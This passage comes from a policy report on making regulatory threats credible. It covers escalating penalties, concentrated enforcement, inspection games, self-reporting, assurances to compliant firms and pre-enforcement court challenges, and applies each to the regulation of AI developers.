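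If the agency stopped escalating but collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution would rise by 164 per cent. To hold the damage constant without escalation, it would have to collect 519 per cent more in fines. Making the steps steeper would add little, since doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce the damage by only 3.3 per cent. The model behind these figures assumes that plants correctly anticipate what regulators will do, and it leaves the inspection policy unchanged. The figures are still good evidence that limited punishment can prevent much more damage if an agency saves it for plants that do not improve.

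The obvious weakness is that a first offence carries only a small penalty. That is tolerable for small leaks, which a plant may have several times a year, but much less so if a developer's first serious violation could cause a $500m accident, because the higher penalties would come too late. An authority could avoid this by starting the scale of penalties with precursor violations, such as a late report or an incomplete test, so that a careless developer would face heavy penalties before it did anything dangerous.

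### Concentrated enforcement

The devices so far make an authority more willing to punish. But a willing authority may be short of staff, and then the threat to each actor depends on how many others are violating. Mark Kleiman, a scholar of drug and crime policy, illustrates this in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) with a classroom where the same teacher and children could end up with either good behavior or disorder. If one child in a well-behaved class throws a spitball, the teacher can deal with him at once. In an unruly class she is busy breaking up a fight, and the children learn that they can get away with almost anything.

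Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) argue in *The dynamics of deterrence* that an authority can move a group from high to low violation by concentrating its punishments. Suppose firms A and B would each comply only if they thought punishment was at least 60 per cent likely, and the regulator has enough lawyers to punish only one of them. If both violate and the regulator picks one at random, each faces a 50 per cent chance of punishment, so both keep violating.

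Now the regulator announces that it will punish firm A if both firms violate. Firm A is then certain to be punished if it violates, so it complies. That leaves the regulator's lawyers free to deal with firm B, which faces the same certainty and also complies. The regulator gets both firms to comply without hiring or punishing anyone. Naming B instead of A would have the same result.

Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022), in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, extend the argument to a long list of taxpayers. Suppose a government can collect by force from only 5 in every 100. If it chooses them at random, everyone paying and nobody paying can both be stable outcomes. If it publishes a ranking, the top five pay because they know it will otherwise force them to. Once they pay, it can threaten the next five, and so on down the list.

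The chain breaks when some taxpayers are unable to pay. The government has to use up its capacity on them and cannot turn it on anyone lower down. If 20 per cent cannot pay, only about the top quarter of the list has reason to. Chassang and colleagues therefore recommend putting people near the top if they owe a lot and are likely to be able to pay. People also need to see the list moving. In the laboratory, a ranking raised more money than random enforcement only when players received updates on their place in it. (In a field trial in Lima, described in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2024), the threats went out in small batches to keep them credible.)

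Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, argue that enforcement achieves more before an illegal market has grown than afterwards. An authority is in the best position when all its targets are still complying, because it then needs only enough capacity to make the first violation unattractive.

The regulator must still be willing to punish firm A if A breaks the rule despite the threat. If punishing A would cost the public $200m, A may doubt the announcement, and B has no reason to believe it either. Naming a law-abiding company as the first target also looks like victimisation. Ranking violators by the date they broke the rule avoids this. Operation Ceasefire, a programme against gang killings in several US cities, prioritised homicides in the order they happened, so that no gang would want to start a war. A regulator could promise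 to put all its lawyers on the first developer to break a rule, whichever it was.

### When it is better to stay flexible

A regulator that has bound itself cannot adjust to what happens, and sometimes this loss of flexibility outweighs the extra deterrence. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, compare an enforcer that fixes its level of investigation in advance with one that waits to see how serious the violation is. The offender chooses the seriousness of the violation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting the violation undoes some or all of the harm, as when police recover stolen goods.

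In one of their numerical examples, where catching the offender undoes all of the harm, the two approaches come out as follows:

| | Enforcer commits in advance | Enforcer responds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the violation | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Chance of detection | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Cost of enforcement | 0.314 | 0.064 |
| Expected harm after enforcement | 0.185 | 0.343 |
| Enforcer's total loss | 0.499 | 0.407 |

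Committing reduces the violation by about a tenth but makes enforcement almost five times as expensive. The flexible enforcer still deters the offender somewhat, because a larger violation would provoke a more thorough investigation, and the offender holds back to avoid one. Leshem and Tabbach suggest this may explain the unspoken truces between police and organised crime.

Flexibility works best when the penalty is small, because a promise to investigate thoroughly then does little to deter offenders. In another of Leshem and Tabbach's examples, commitment is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds a quarter of the offender's gain. Commitment also works better when extra investigation is inexpensive, because a flexible enforcer would then react so sharply to a serious violation that the offender could escape most of the scrutiny by violating a little less.

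The comparison somewhat understates the value of commitment, because the enforcer in the model can only promise the same level of investigation for every violation, large or small. Leshem and Tabbach exclude a promise to investigate only if a violation occurs, because they think it would be costly to set up and probably not credible.

Their case for flexibility also depends on the harm being reversible. A flexible enforcer investigates because it hopes to recover stolen goods or make a polluter clean up a spill. After the developer's $500m accident there is nothing to recover, so a flexible enforcer has no reason to investigate, and the developer can work this out before it skips the test.

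## How does a threat work when violations are hard to see?

A regulator that is willing to punish a violation may never learn that it happened. If a developer releases a model without running a required safety test, the only evidence may be on the developer's own computers. To isolate this problem, we can assume that the regulator punishes every violation it detects and never punishes a developer that complied (q = 1 and r = 0). The developer then complies if the probability of detection times the fine, p × F, is larger than its gain from violating.

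### A larger fine in place of better detection

The obvious remedy for a low chance of detection (p) is a high fine (F). *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) makes the economic case for it. Catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries, whereas a fine costs society very little because it only transfers money. An authority that halves the chance of detection and doubles the fine keeps the same expected penalty and saves on police. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to cut detection almost to zero and raise the fine to match. If a developer would gain $100m by skipping the test, the fine would have to exceed $333m to deter it at a 30 per cent chance of detection, $2bn at 5 per cent, and $10bn at 1 per cent.

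Becker noted that a very severe punishment can lower the chance of conviction, because judges and juries may refuse to convict. He accepted Jeremy Bentham's rule that a punishment should be more severe the less certain it is, but only for an authority that cannot change the chance of detection. If the authority can change both, he argued, it should usually increase both for more harmful offences. American figures for 1960 fitted this, since the more serious felonies had higher conviction rates and longer sentences. A regulator that does not know how to detect a violation can adjust only the fine, so Bentham's rule applies to it.

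The trade-off also depends on how offenders feel about risk. A small chance of a huge fine is more of a gamble than a large chance of a moderate one, so it deters cautious people more and risk-seekers less. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. In his model, this means offenders like risk.

### What a large fine cannot do

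A company can take large risks even if it doesn't like risk, because the law cannot take more than the company owns. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100m might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it could never pay for most of them. For the same reason, if the chance of detection is below 5 per cent, no fine, however large, will deter a developer with assets of $2bn from a violation that would gain it $100m.

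Shavell found that the choice of liability rule can make up for some of this. Suppose a developer worth $1bn could cause a $5bn accident. Spending $25m on precautions would cut the chance of the accident from 3 to 1 per cent, reducing the expected harm to the public by $100m. If the developer must pay for any accident it causes (strict liability), the precautions save it only 2 per cent of $1bn, or $20m, so it doesn't take them. If it must pay only when it failed to take precautions (negligence), taking them saves it 3 per cent of $1bn, or $30m, so it does. But under negligence a court must work out after an accident which precautions the developer took, and that may be as hard to see as the original violation.

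Compulsory insurance would put more money behind the penalty. Few companies with small assets will buy enough voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid themselves. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, that share would be seven-tenths. But insurance shifts the cost of carelessness to the insurer. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solution to the Judgment-Proof Problem*, concluded that compulsory cover tends to improve precautions if insurers can observe them and to weaken them if insurers cannot. Compulsory insurance will therefore not help much if the insurer knows no more than the regulator about what happens inside a developer.

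Very large fines for small violations create a different problem, because they can leave offenders with no further penalty to fear for larger ones. Stigler (1974, first published 1970) observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has committed an assault has no further reason to stop short of murder. Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence. If a regulator threatened to bankrupt any developer that filed an incomplete report, a developer that had already filed one would lose nothing more by releasing a dangerous model. This limits how far an authority can use precursor rules to make up for poor detection, since the penalties for early violations have to leave room for higher penalties for later ones.

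Stigler also noticed that an offender who repeats an offence is much easier to catch. If each violation has a 5 per cent chance of detection, a company that commits 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once. The chance is probably higher in practice, because the authority learns the company's habits. Violations that a company needs to commit only once are therefore the hardest to deter.

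Offenders can also lower the probability of detection themselves. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best when offenders can spend money to avoid detection. For example, a developer that gains $100m from a violation could cut its chance of detection from 30 to 10 per cent by spending $40m on concealment.

| Fine | Expected cost of violating openly | Expected cost of violating and hiding it | Developer's choice |
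|---|---|---|---|
| $150m | $45m | $55m | violates openly |
| $400m | $120m | $80m | violates and hides it |
| $700m | $210m | $110m | complies |

When the fine rises from $150m to $400m, the developer still breaks the rule but hides the violation, which cuts the regulator's chance of finding out by two-thirds. Only a fine above $600m would deter this developer, and a developer with more to gain would still conceal its violation at that level.

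Evidence from pollution control also suggests that a severe penalty is a poor substitute for a likely one. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2014) examined the wastewater of 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Where enforcement was already strong, raising either the likelihood or the size of penalties reduced pollution, and likelihood had the greater effect. Where enforcement was weak, raising either was followed by more pollution. They suggest that a weak threat undermines managers' own wish to obey the law without giving them much financial reason to do so. Their data cover discharges and penalties but not motives, so this explanation is partly conjecture. Still, the finding that likelihood and severity reinforce each other counts against the idea that a huge fine will make up for a tiny chance of detection.

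### The inspection game

So far we have treated p as given. In reality an inspector has to decide whether to look, and looking wastes money if the actor is complying. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare dodging among its applications.

In a simple model, the inspector decides whether to check while the actor decides whether to violate, and neither knows the other's choice. A check always reveals any violation.

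| | Actor complies | Actor violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector does not check | inspector 0, actor 0 | inspector −5, actor 1 |
| Inspector checks | inspector −1, actor 0 | inspector −2, actor −4 |

A check costs the inspector 1, and a violation costs the inspector much less if it is caught in time. If the inspector always checked, the actor would always comply, and the inspector would soon prefer to save the money by not checking. But the actor would always violate if there were never any checks. No pair of fixed plans is stable, so in equilibrium both sides must be unpredictable.

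Let y be the probability that the inspector checks. An actor that violates gets 1 if the inspector doesn't check and −4 if the inspector does, for an average of 1 − 5y. Complying gives it 0, so it is indifferent between the two only if y is 20 per cent.

Let x be the chance that the actor violates. The inspector's expected payoff is −1 − x if it checks and −5x if it does not. These are equal, at −1.25, when x is 25 per cent. In equilibrium, the inspector checks 20 per cent of the time and the actor violates 25 per cent of the time.

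If the actor's loss when caught rises from 4 to 8, violating is worth 1 − 9y on average, so the inspector needs to check only one time in nine to keep the actor undecided. But x depends only on the inspector's payoffs, which have not changed, so the actor still violates 25 per cent of the time. The inspector's expected payoff is still −1.25, and it now catches one violation in nine instead of one in five.

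The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989 and concluded that heavier penalties do not reduce crime. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) states the general principle that each side's equilibrium behaviour depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. A heavier penalty at first frightens the actor into complying more often. The inspector then finds fewer violations and so checks less often, and the actor notices and starts violating again.

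By the same principle, an authority can reduce violations by changing the inspector's payoffs. If a check cost 0.5 instead of 1, the violation rate would fall from 25 to 12.5 per cent. If the inspector instead received a bonus of 1 for each violation it caught, the rate would fall to 20 per cent. In this game, spending money to make inspections cheaper reduces violations more than raising the fine does.

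Tsebelis's conclusion drew considerable criticism. In 1990 William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook questioned whether a single game between two players could represent policing, in which the same parties meet repeatedly. Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen argued in 1992 that the result depends on both sides choosing at the same time from a short list of options. The equilibrium also requires the actor to mix violating and complying in precise proportions, even though it gains nothing by getting them right. *Finite Population Dynamics* instead models finite groups of citizens and inspectors who adapt gradually, and claims that this removes the paradox. In a laboratory experiment that Heiko Rauhut published in 2009, heavier punishment led to fewer inspections, as Tsebelis predicted, but also to less theft.

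Higher fines may still have an effect, but an authority probably loses some of their benefit if it cuts inspections whenever violations become rare. It may not know that monitoring has lapsed. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders the monitor catches. A low number could mean that few people are offending or that the monitor is not looking. When punishments are severe, a low number is expected, so the monitor's idleness is harder to spot and deterrence can fall as the punishment rises.

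### Announcing the inspections

The inspector in the game does badly because the actor cannot rely on it to check. Suppose the inspector could commit in advance to checking 21 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than before. Violating would then be worth 1 − 5 × 0.21, or −0.05, so the actor would comply. The inspector's average loss would fall from 1.25 to 0.21, all of it from checking.

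Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The mathematician Michael Maschler introduced it in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes it as a natural fit for inspections. An inspector can publish its plans, but an actor with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it will violate the rules some of the time. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on verification, uses the idea to study which inspections deter violations, because most inspected parties comply and much of the earlier theory assumed they would not.

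Leadership also makes larger fines useful to the inspector, which gains nothing from them if it cannot commit itself. If the actor would lose 8 when caught, the inspector has to promise checks only slightly more than one time in nine, and its cost falls by nearly half, to about 0.11.

However, the inspector's promise to check has a version of the commitment problem. Once the actor complies, every check wastes 1, so the inspector will be tempted to skip it. Some of the devices that make punishment believable can also help here, such as the audit manager in Melumad and Mookherjee's model.

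*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models a regulator that sets pollution limits for a firm without knowing how cleanly the firm can operate. The regulator can pay for an inspection to find out. It can commit to the limits in advance but not to inspecting, so it promises that if it fails to inspect when it should, it will impose a limit so strict that the firm would rather shut down. Because the regulator wants the firm to stay open, it inspects. A permit that lapses automatically unless the regulator has inspected the site might have a similar effect, if the regulator wants the activity to continue. The inspections in the model reveal how cleanly the firm can operate, not whether it has broken a rule, so the extension to hidden violations is only suggestive.

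An inspector with a limited budget has to be careful about timing as well. Von Stengel analyses games in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and the actor can see each visit. For example, an inspector might have one visit to use over four quarters and face an actor that wants to violate once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if caught. The inspector should visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If it has not yet used its visit, it should go in the second quarter with probability 1/4, in the third with probability 1/3, and in the fourth for certain. Even against this schedule, the actor can expect to gain 0.6 by waiting for the visit and violating in a later quarter, because there is a 60 per cent chance that the visit comes before the last quarter.

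*Recursive Inspection Games* shows that when the inspector can announce its schedule, the actor complies with certainty, but only while inspections remain. An authority with a fixed number of visits a year should therefore keep companies from learning that it has used them all, or hold at least one in reserve.

An inspector that expects to be around for a long time may not need to commit formally, because later actors will judge it by its record. Luciano Andreozzi showed in *Inspection Games with Long-Run Inspectors* (2010) that such an inspector can do as well as one that has committed formally. In the example, skipping a check saves 1 today, but a reputation for not checking would leave the inspector about 1.05 worse off in every later round, the difference between 1.25 and 0.2.

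The threat works only if actors can see the inspector's record, and a record of random checks is hard to interpret. An honest inspector who checks one case in five will skip the other four, so a single skipped case is little evidence of idleness. The chance that an honest inspector would skip twenty cases in a row is about 1 in 87, so an actor who saw that might reasonably become suspicious. With a handful of companies and a few inspections a year, it could take several years to tell a diligent inspector from an idle one. Publishing the number of inspections would help, and so would choosing the dates by a lottery that outsiders could verify.

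### When the authority cannot tell who did it

An inspector who visits a company knows whose violation they have found, but sometimes the authority sees only the harm. If AI agents broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the regulator might know that someone had broken a rule but not which developer was responsible.

Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky studied this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender. The defender wants to punish only the guilty party but receives an unreliable clue about who attacked. As a result, the attackers' incentives depend on one another, even if they never communicate.

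Suppose either developer A or developer B is responsible for the hospital break-in, and the clues point to the right one 70 per cent of the time. The regulator will punish a developer only if it is at least 60 per cent sure of its guilt. If A and B were initially equally likely suspects, clues pointing to B make the regulator 70 per cent sure that B is guilty, so it punishes B.

Now A becomes more reckless, so before looking at the clues, the regulator thinks A is twice as likely as B to be responsible. Clues that point to B could easily be misleading evidence of another break-in by A. The chance that B is guilty is now 0.7 / (0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or 54 per cent, and the regulator does not punish B. Although the rule and the penalty have not changed, B has less to fear and can take more risks. One careless company can therefore weaken the threat against all the others, and restraining the most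 reckless company makes the clues against everyone else more convincing.

Better surveillance can weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues found that this can happen when a defender gets better only at noticing attacks or only at identifying attackers, though improving both together strengthens deterrence. For example, a more sensitive system might detect extra break-ins that leave very faint traces. If the regulator could not tell the faint traces from the clear ones, the average clue might point to the right culprit only 55 per cent of the time, and the regulator would no longer be sure enough to punish anyone. Methods for tracing incidents to particular companies may therefore be more useful than methods for counting incidents.

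### Reduced penalties for owning up

The violator usually knows exactly what happened, so an authority can try to get violators to report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that it can do this without weakening deterrence. The authority has to guarantee those who report a penalty equal to, or slightly below, the expected penalty for staying silent.

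If a developer that breaks the rule and stays silent faces a 30 per cent chance of detection and a $1bn fine, it expects to pay $300m. The authority therefore charges $300m to a developer that comes forward. A developer that would gain $100m from violating still complies, and one that would gain $400m still violates but now reports it. The authority saves money because it need not examine developers that have confessed. If 20 out of 100 developers violate and the authority examines 30 per cent of them all, it carries out 30 examinations. If the 20 violators report themselves, it examines 30 per cent of the remaining 80, which is 24.

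The savings are larger when the authority knows about the harm and is looking for the culprit, as with the break-in at the hospital. One confession then ends the investigation and clears the other suspects. Kaplow and Shavell add that early reports can limit the damage, as when a company reports a toxic spill in time for someone to contain it.

Self-reporting also reduces the incentive to conceal violations. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, noted that people who report themselves do not spend money to avoid detection. In the concealment example with a $400m fine, the developer spent $40m hiding its violation and expected to pay another $40m in fines. It would accept a reporting penalty of just under $80m instead. The authority would collect nearly twice as much on average and would learn of the violation, perhaps early enough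 to delay the release.

Self-reporting cannot make up for a low chance of detection. If that chance, p, were 5 per cent, a developer facing a $1bn fine would not report if doing so meant paying more than $50m. It could skip the test, gain $100m, confess, pay $50m and still be $50m better off. The authority could use the money it saves on examinations to raise p, but it would still need a threat against developers that stay silent.

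Kaplow and Shavell thought that authorities made too little use of the idea in practice, since they often offered only modest discounts even when violators had a good chance of escaping. A violator may also stay silent because it underestimates the risk of detection or knows that its violation is unusually hard to find. Some violators do not know that they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not realise that a chemical it uses is on the list of regulated toxic substances. A developer might similarly fail to recognise that its model has a capability that the law requires it to report.

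In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the reporting penalty is set so that every violator confesses. If examinations are sometimes wrong, only innocent companies ever receive the full $1bn fine. An authority that understood this would have little reason to keep examining companies that had reported nothing, since any violation it found would be an error. But if it stopped, violators would have no reason to confess. It therefore has to commit to examining companies it believes are innocent, and each examination risks wrongly punishing one of them.

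## What protects an actor that complies?

A company deciding whether to follow a rule has to weigh the risk of mistaken punishment if it complies, r, against the risk of punishment if it cheats. A regulator promises every company it threatens, usually implicitly, that it won't punish the company for complying, just as Schelling's gunman promises not to shoot if the listener stops.

Governments tend to neglect assurances that actors who comply won't be punished. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) counted threats and assurances in US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found about thirteen times as many threats.

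### The assurance dilemma

Pauly, a political scientist, argues that the steps that make a threat more believable tend to weaken the promise to spare an actor that complies. He calls this the assurance dilemma. A state that masses troops on a border shows that it is able and willing to attack, but the other side may conclude that the attack will come even if it complies. By the counts he cites, American threats have worked in only 18 to 31 per cent of cases, although the United States is usually much stronger than its opponent. Those figures don't prove that poor assurances are to blame, since states may make most of their threats against opponents who were always likely to resist.

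A coercer might punish a compliant target for several reasons. It may have wanted to attack all along. It may have attached the same punishment to several demands, so meeting one brings no relief. (Schelling noticed that his children defied him when he was "mad already".) Its allies or legislature may keep punishing the target after the coercer is satisfied. Compliance may also reveal something that angers the coercer or prompts new demands.

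South Africa's government built nuclear weapons while it was under sanctions over apartheid. According to Pauly, its leaders saw that giving up the weapons would not lift the sanctions, so they had little reason to do it. Iraq's leaders came to a similar view of the sanctions on their country in the 1990s. The United States and Britain took more trouble to reassure Libya. They had penetrated the black-market network that supplied its nuclear programme, and they showed Libyan officials what they knew, so that a confession would reveal little new. Muammar Qaddafi gave up the programme in 2003. Eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow him, which probably made later promises to spare those who comply harder to believe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* treats power and a reputation for restraint as what determines whether targets believe such promises.

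A promise can also fail because of events unrelated to the bargain. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees, and in return the United States let $6bn of frozen Iranian oil revenue move to Qatar. The next month Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States then pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had spent any of it.

A developer may also worry that admitting a safety failure to one agency will give evidence to a second agency, several state attorneys general and the lawyers of anyone who was hurt. Kaplow and Shavell would reduce the penalty for actors who report their own violations, but that reduction is worth much less if only one of these parties has agreed to it.

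Pauly's case studies all concern nuclear programmes and governments that deeply distrusted each other. He concentrates on compellence, where the target often has to trust the coercer to stop a punishment that has already begun, and he accepts that deterrent threats are somewhat more reassuring. He also reports that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 when nobody was offering it assurances, so a frightening enough threat can win partial concessions without them.

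Under the deterrence condition, (p·q − r)·F > g, tougher enforcement weakens the threat only when it adds more percentage points to r, the chance that a compliant actor is punished, than to p·q, the chance that a violator is. A bounty for convictions might do that, but an automatic fine for a late report hardly could, because a company that files on time can prove it. In the original example, a developer that skipped a test had a 15 per cent chance of punishment and one that complied had a 2 per cent chance. If a more zealous regulator doubled both figures, the gap would grow from 13 to 26 percentage points, and the developer would have more reason to comply. But the compliant developer's expected loss would also double, from $20m to $40m, which matters if it can take its business elsewhere.

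### Mistakes and vague rules

Suppose a rule limits an AI product to dangerous answers on at most 5 per cent of a certain kind of question. The regulator tests each product on a random sample of these questions and fines the company if too many of its answers are dangerous. One company complies because its product has a true failure rate of 4 per cent, while another breaks the rule with a rate of 6 per cent.

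| Test | Chance that the violator pays | Chance that the complier pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, fine for 6 or more failures | 56% | 21% | 35 points |
| 100 questions, fine for 8 or more failures | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| 1,000 questions, fine for 51 or more failures | 90% | 5% | 85 points |

The difference, p·q − r, determines how much the fine deters. A regulator worried about the 21 per cent could forgive a couple more failures, but the threat would then lose almost half its force. A longer test would instead protect the honest company just as well and make the same fine deter more than twice as much as it did originally.

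More testing does not help when the rule's meaning is unclear. If the law in the original example required an "adequate" safety test, a developer could run a careful one and still fear that the regulator would reject it. The developer expects a 15 per cent chance of punishment for anything the regulator considers a violation. If it thinks the chance of rejection is more than one in three, then r, its chance of being punished despite running the test, exceeds 5 per cent, and it does better by skipping the test.

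Vagueness can also make people too careful. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that someone unsure where a court will draw the line may do more than the law requires, because each extra precaution lowers the chance of a penalty. If the uncertainty is too great, extra care does little to lower that chance, and people may do less than the law requires. A regulator that keeps its standard vague to encourage extra caution therefore can't be sure that companies will respond that way.

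Legislatures can reduce the risk with a safe harbour, a provision that treats anyone who takes the listed steps as having complied. But companies may then take only those steps, even when they know of a danger that the list omits.

Courts sometimes hold officials to what they have said. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the US Supreme Court overturned the convictions of three witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after the commission told them they were entitled to refuse. This protection makes an official assurance more credible because the authority can't withdraw it once it becomes inconvenient.

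### Joining, cheating or staying out

Some regimes depend on companies agreeing to take part, as when an international body offers benefits to developers that accept inspections. In August 2026 a contributor to an online forum, who reports no formal training in game theory, posted a simple model of a developer's choice in that position. In this report's notation, the payoffs are:

| Choice | Payoff |
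|---|---|
| Join and comply | V − C − r·F |
| Join and cheat | V + G − H − p·q·F |
| Stay out | 0 |

The author's illustrative inputs, in units such as billions of euros, are 0.48 for the value of membership (V), 0.20 for the cost of following the rules (C), 0.35 for the extra gain from secretly breaking them (G) and 0.10 for the cost of hiding the breach (H). The chance of punishment is 50 per cent for a member that cheats and 6 per cent for an honest one.

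Complying is better than cheating if (0.50 − 0.06)·F is greater than 0.35 + 0.20 − 0.10, so the fine F must exceed about 1.02. This is the deterrence condition with g equal to 0.45. Complying is better than staying out if 0.48 − 0.20 − 0.06·F is greater than zero, so the fine must be below about 4.67. A fine above that limit would stop cheating but would also drive away honest developers, because they would have to pay it 6 per cent of the time.

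Mistakes raise the minimum fine and lower the maximum. If r doubles to 12 per cent, the fine has to be between 1.18 and 2.33, and if r rises above about 19 per cent, no fine works. Better detection lowers the minimum and does not change the maximum, as long as it does not also produce more false accusations.

In the model, membership is worth more when the regime covers more of the world's advanced AI capacity. The value of 0.48 is based on 60 per cent coverage. At 30 per cent, V falls to 0.24 and the highest fine an honest developer would tolerate falls to 0.67, well below the 1.02 needed to prevent cheating. A new regime with few members may therefore need to offer something besides the prospect of other members, such as access to a large market.

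The upper limit on the fine depends heavily on the assumption that staying out costs nothing. A national law usually applies to any company that sells in the country, so a developer can escape it only by giving up those customers. If that cost the developer 1 instead of 0, the highest tolerable fine would rise from 4.67 to about 21. The limit therefore seriously constrains a voluntary international scheme but constrains the government of a large market much less.

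In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study the same trade-off with more advanced mathematics. They ask when a regulator that can test products only from outside can keep all non-compliant companies out of a market without also losing compliant ones. In their scheme, a company pays to enter and receives a licence that limits its earnings based on its test results.

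Suppose a company pays $10m to enter a market, and its licence lets it earn $30m if its product passes a test and nothing if it fails. A compliant company with an 80 per cent chance of passing expects to earn $24m, so it enters. A non-compliant company with a 30 per cent chance expects to earn $9m, so it stays away. An imperfect test can therefore deter non-compliant companies, although one compliant company in five will still fail it and lose its $10m.

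Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work only if every random mixture of non-compliant products is also non-compliant. (There is also a technical condition about borderline cases.) Many natural rules fail this requirement. For example, a rule might require a medical system to be right more than 70 per cent of the time for men and for women. One model scores 90 per cent for men and 60 for women, and another scores the reverse. Both break the rule, but a company that assigns each patient to one of them at random scores 75 per cent for both groups and passes.

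If the regulator designs its licences to keep that company out, it will also exclude an honest company whose single model scores 75 per cent for everyone, because the two have the same test results. It is debatable whether the random assignment is cheating, since men and women do get the accuracy the rule requires. The result is more worrying for long checklists because, even if each item is enforceable alone, together they may force the regulator either to admit some violators or to turn away some companies that comply.

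### Suing before breaking the rule

A company may also believe that a rule is unlawful. It could break the rule and raise that objection when the authority prosecutes, but it would face the penalty if the judge disagreed. American courts often let it sue without breaking the rule first, which is called a pre-enforcement challenge.

The leading case is *Ex parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had cut railway rates and threatened railways and their staff with such heavy penalties that nobody could safely break the law to test it. The Supreme Court held that penalties severe enough to frighten a company out of going to court were unconstitutional. It also held that federal judges could order a state official not to enforce an unconstitutional law, even though the state was immune from suit. So a legislature that raises F to make up for weak enforcement can give companies another argument against the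 law.

In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a man to challenge a law without first being arrested under it. Police had told him they would arrest him if he did not leave a shopping centre where he was handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War. He left, and they arrested a companion who stayed. *Babbitt v. United Farm Workers* (1979) set out the usual test. The person suing must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law forbids, and must face a "credible threat of prosecution". Arizona had never used the criminal penalty at issue, but it had not ruled out using it.

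In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously let an anti-abortion group challenge an Ohio law against false campaign statements because the threat of enforcement was credible. The group wanted to repeat claims about a congressman that a state elections panel had already found to be probable violations. The state often handled such complaints, and anyone could file one, including political opponents with no duty to be fair. Letting anyone file complaints made punishment more likely, but it also made the law easier to challenge.

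In these cases, a threat that is credible enough to deter a company can also be credible enough for the company to sue over. Past prosecutions, official warnings and a refusal to rule out enforcement all help convince the company that the threat is real, and the company can show the same evidence to a judge. The authority can try to end the case by saying that it does not intend to enforce the rule, but every other company will hear that too and lower its estimate of q.

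The legal test and the deterrence condition don't match exactly. A company may obey because it fears a tiny chance of a ruinous penalty, even if a judge would consider prosecution too unlikely to let the company sue. A company that is allowed to sue may still lose, and losing may make the threat stronger than before, since neither that company nor its competitors can then put much hope in the same legal argument.

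In 2021, Texas banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy with a law that deterred clinics but left them almost nobody to sue. The law barred state officials from enforcing the ban and instead let any private person sue those who performed or assisted a banned abortion, for at least $10,000. Abortions in the state roughly halved in the first month. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court held that clinics could not sue the state's judges, court clerks or attorney general to stop the ban. It let them proceed only against some licensing officials, and the Texas Supreme Court then ruled that those officials could not enforce the ban either. Clinics could therefore no longer use an *Ex parte Young* suit to test the law before breaking it.

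### xAI's challenge to California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought a pre-enforcement challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the sources of the data and whether they include personal information. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company argues that the law would destroy its trade secrets and force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment.

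AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the state would probably enforce it through a general law against unfair competition, and its justice department has asked for money to do so. That request makes enforcement more believable, but it would also make it hard for California to argue that xAI has no reason to fear enforcement.

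Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech, which governments have more freedom to regulate. xAI had to show that it was likely to win on this point, but he saw only a "distinct possibility" that it would.

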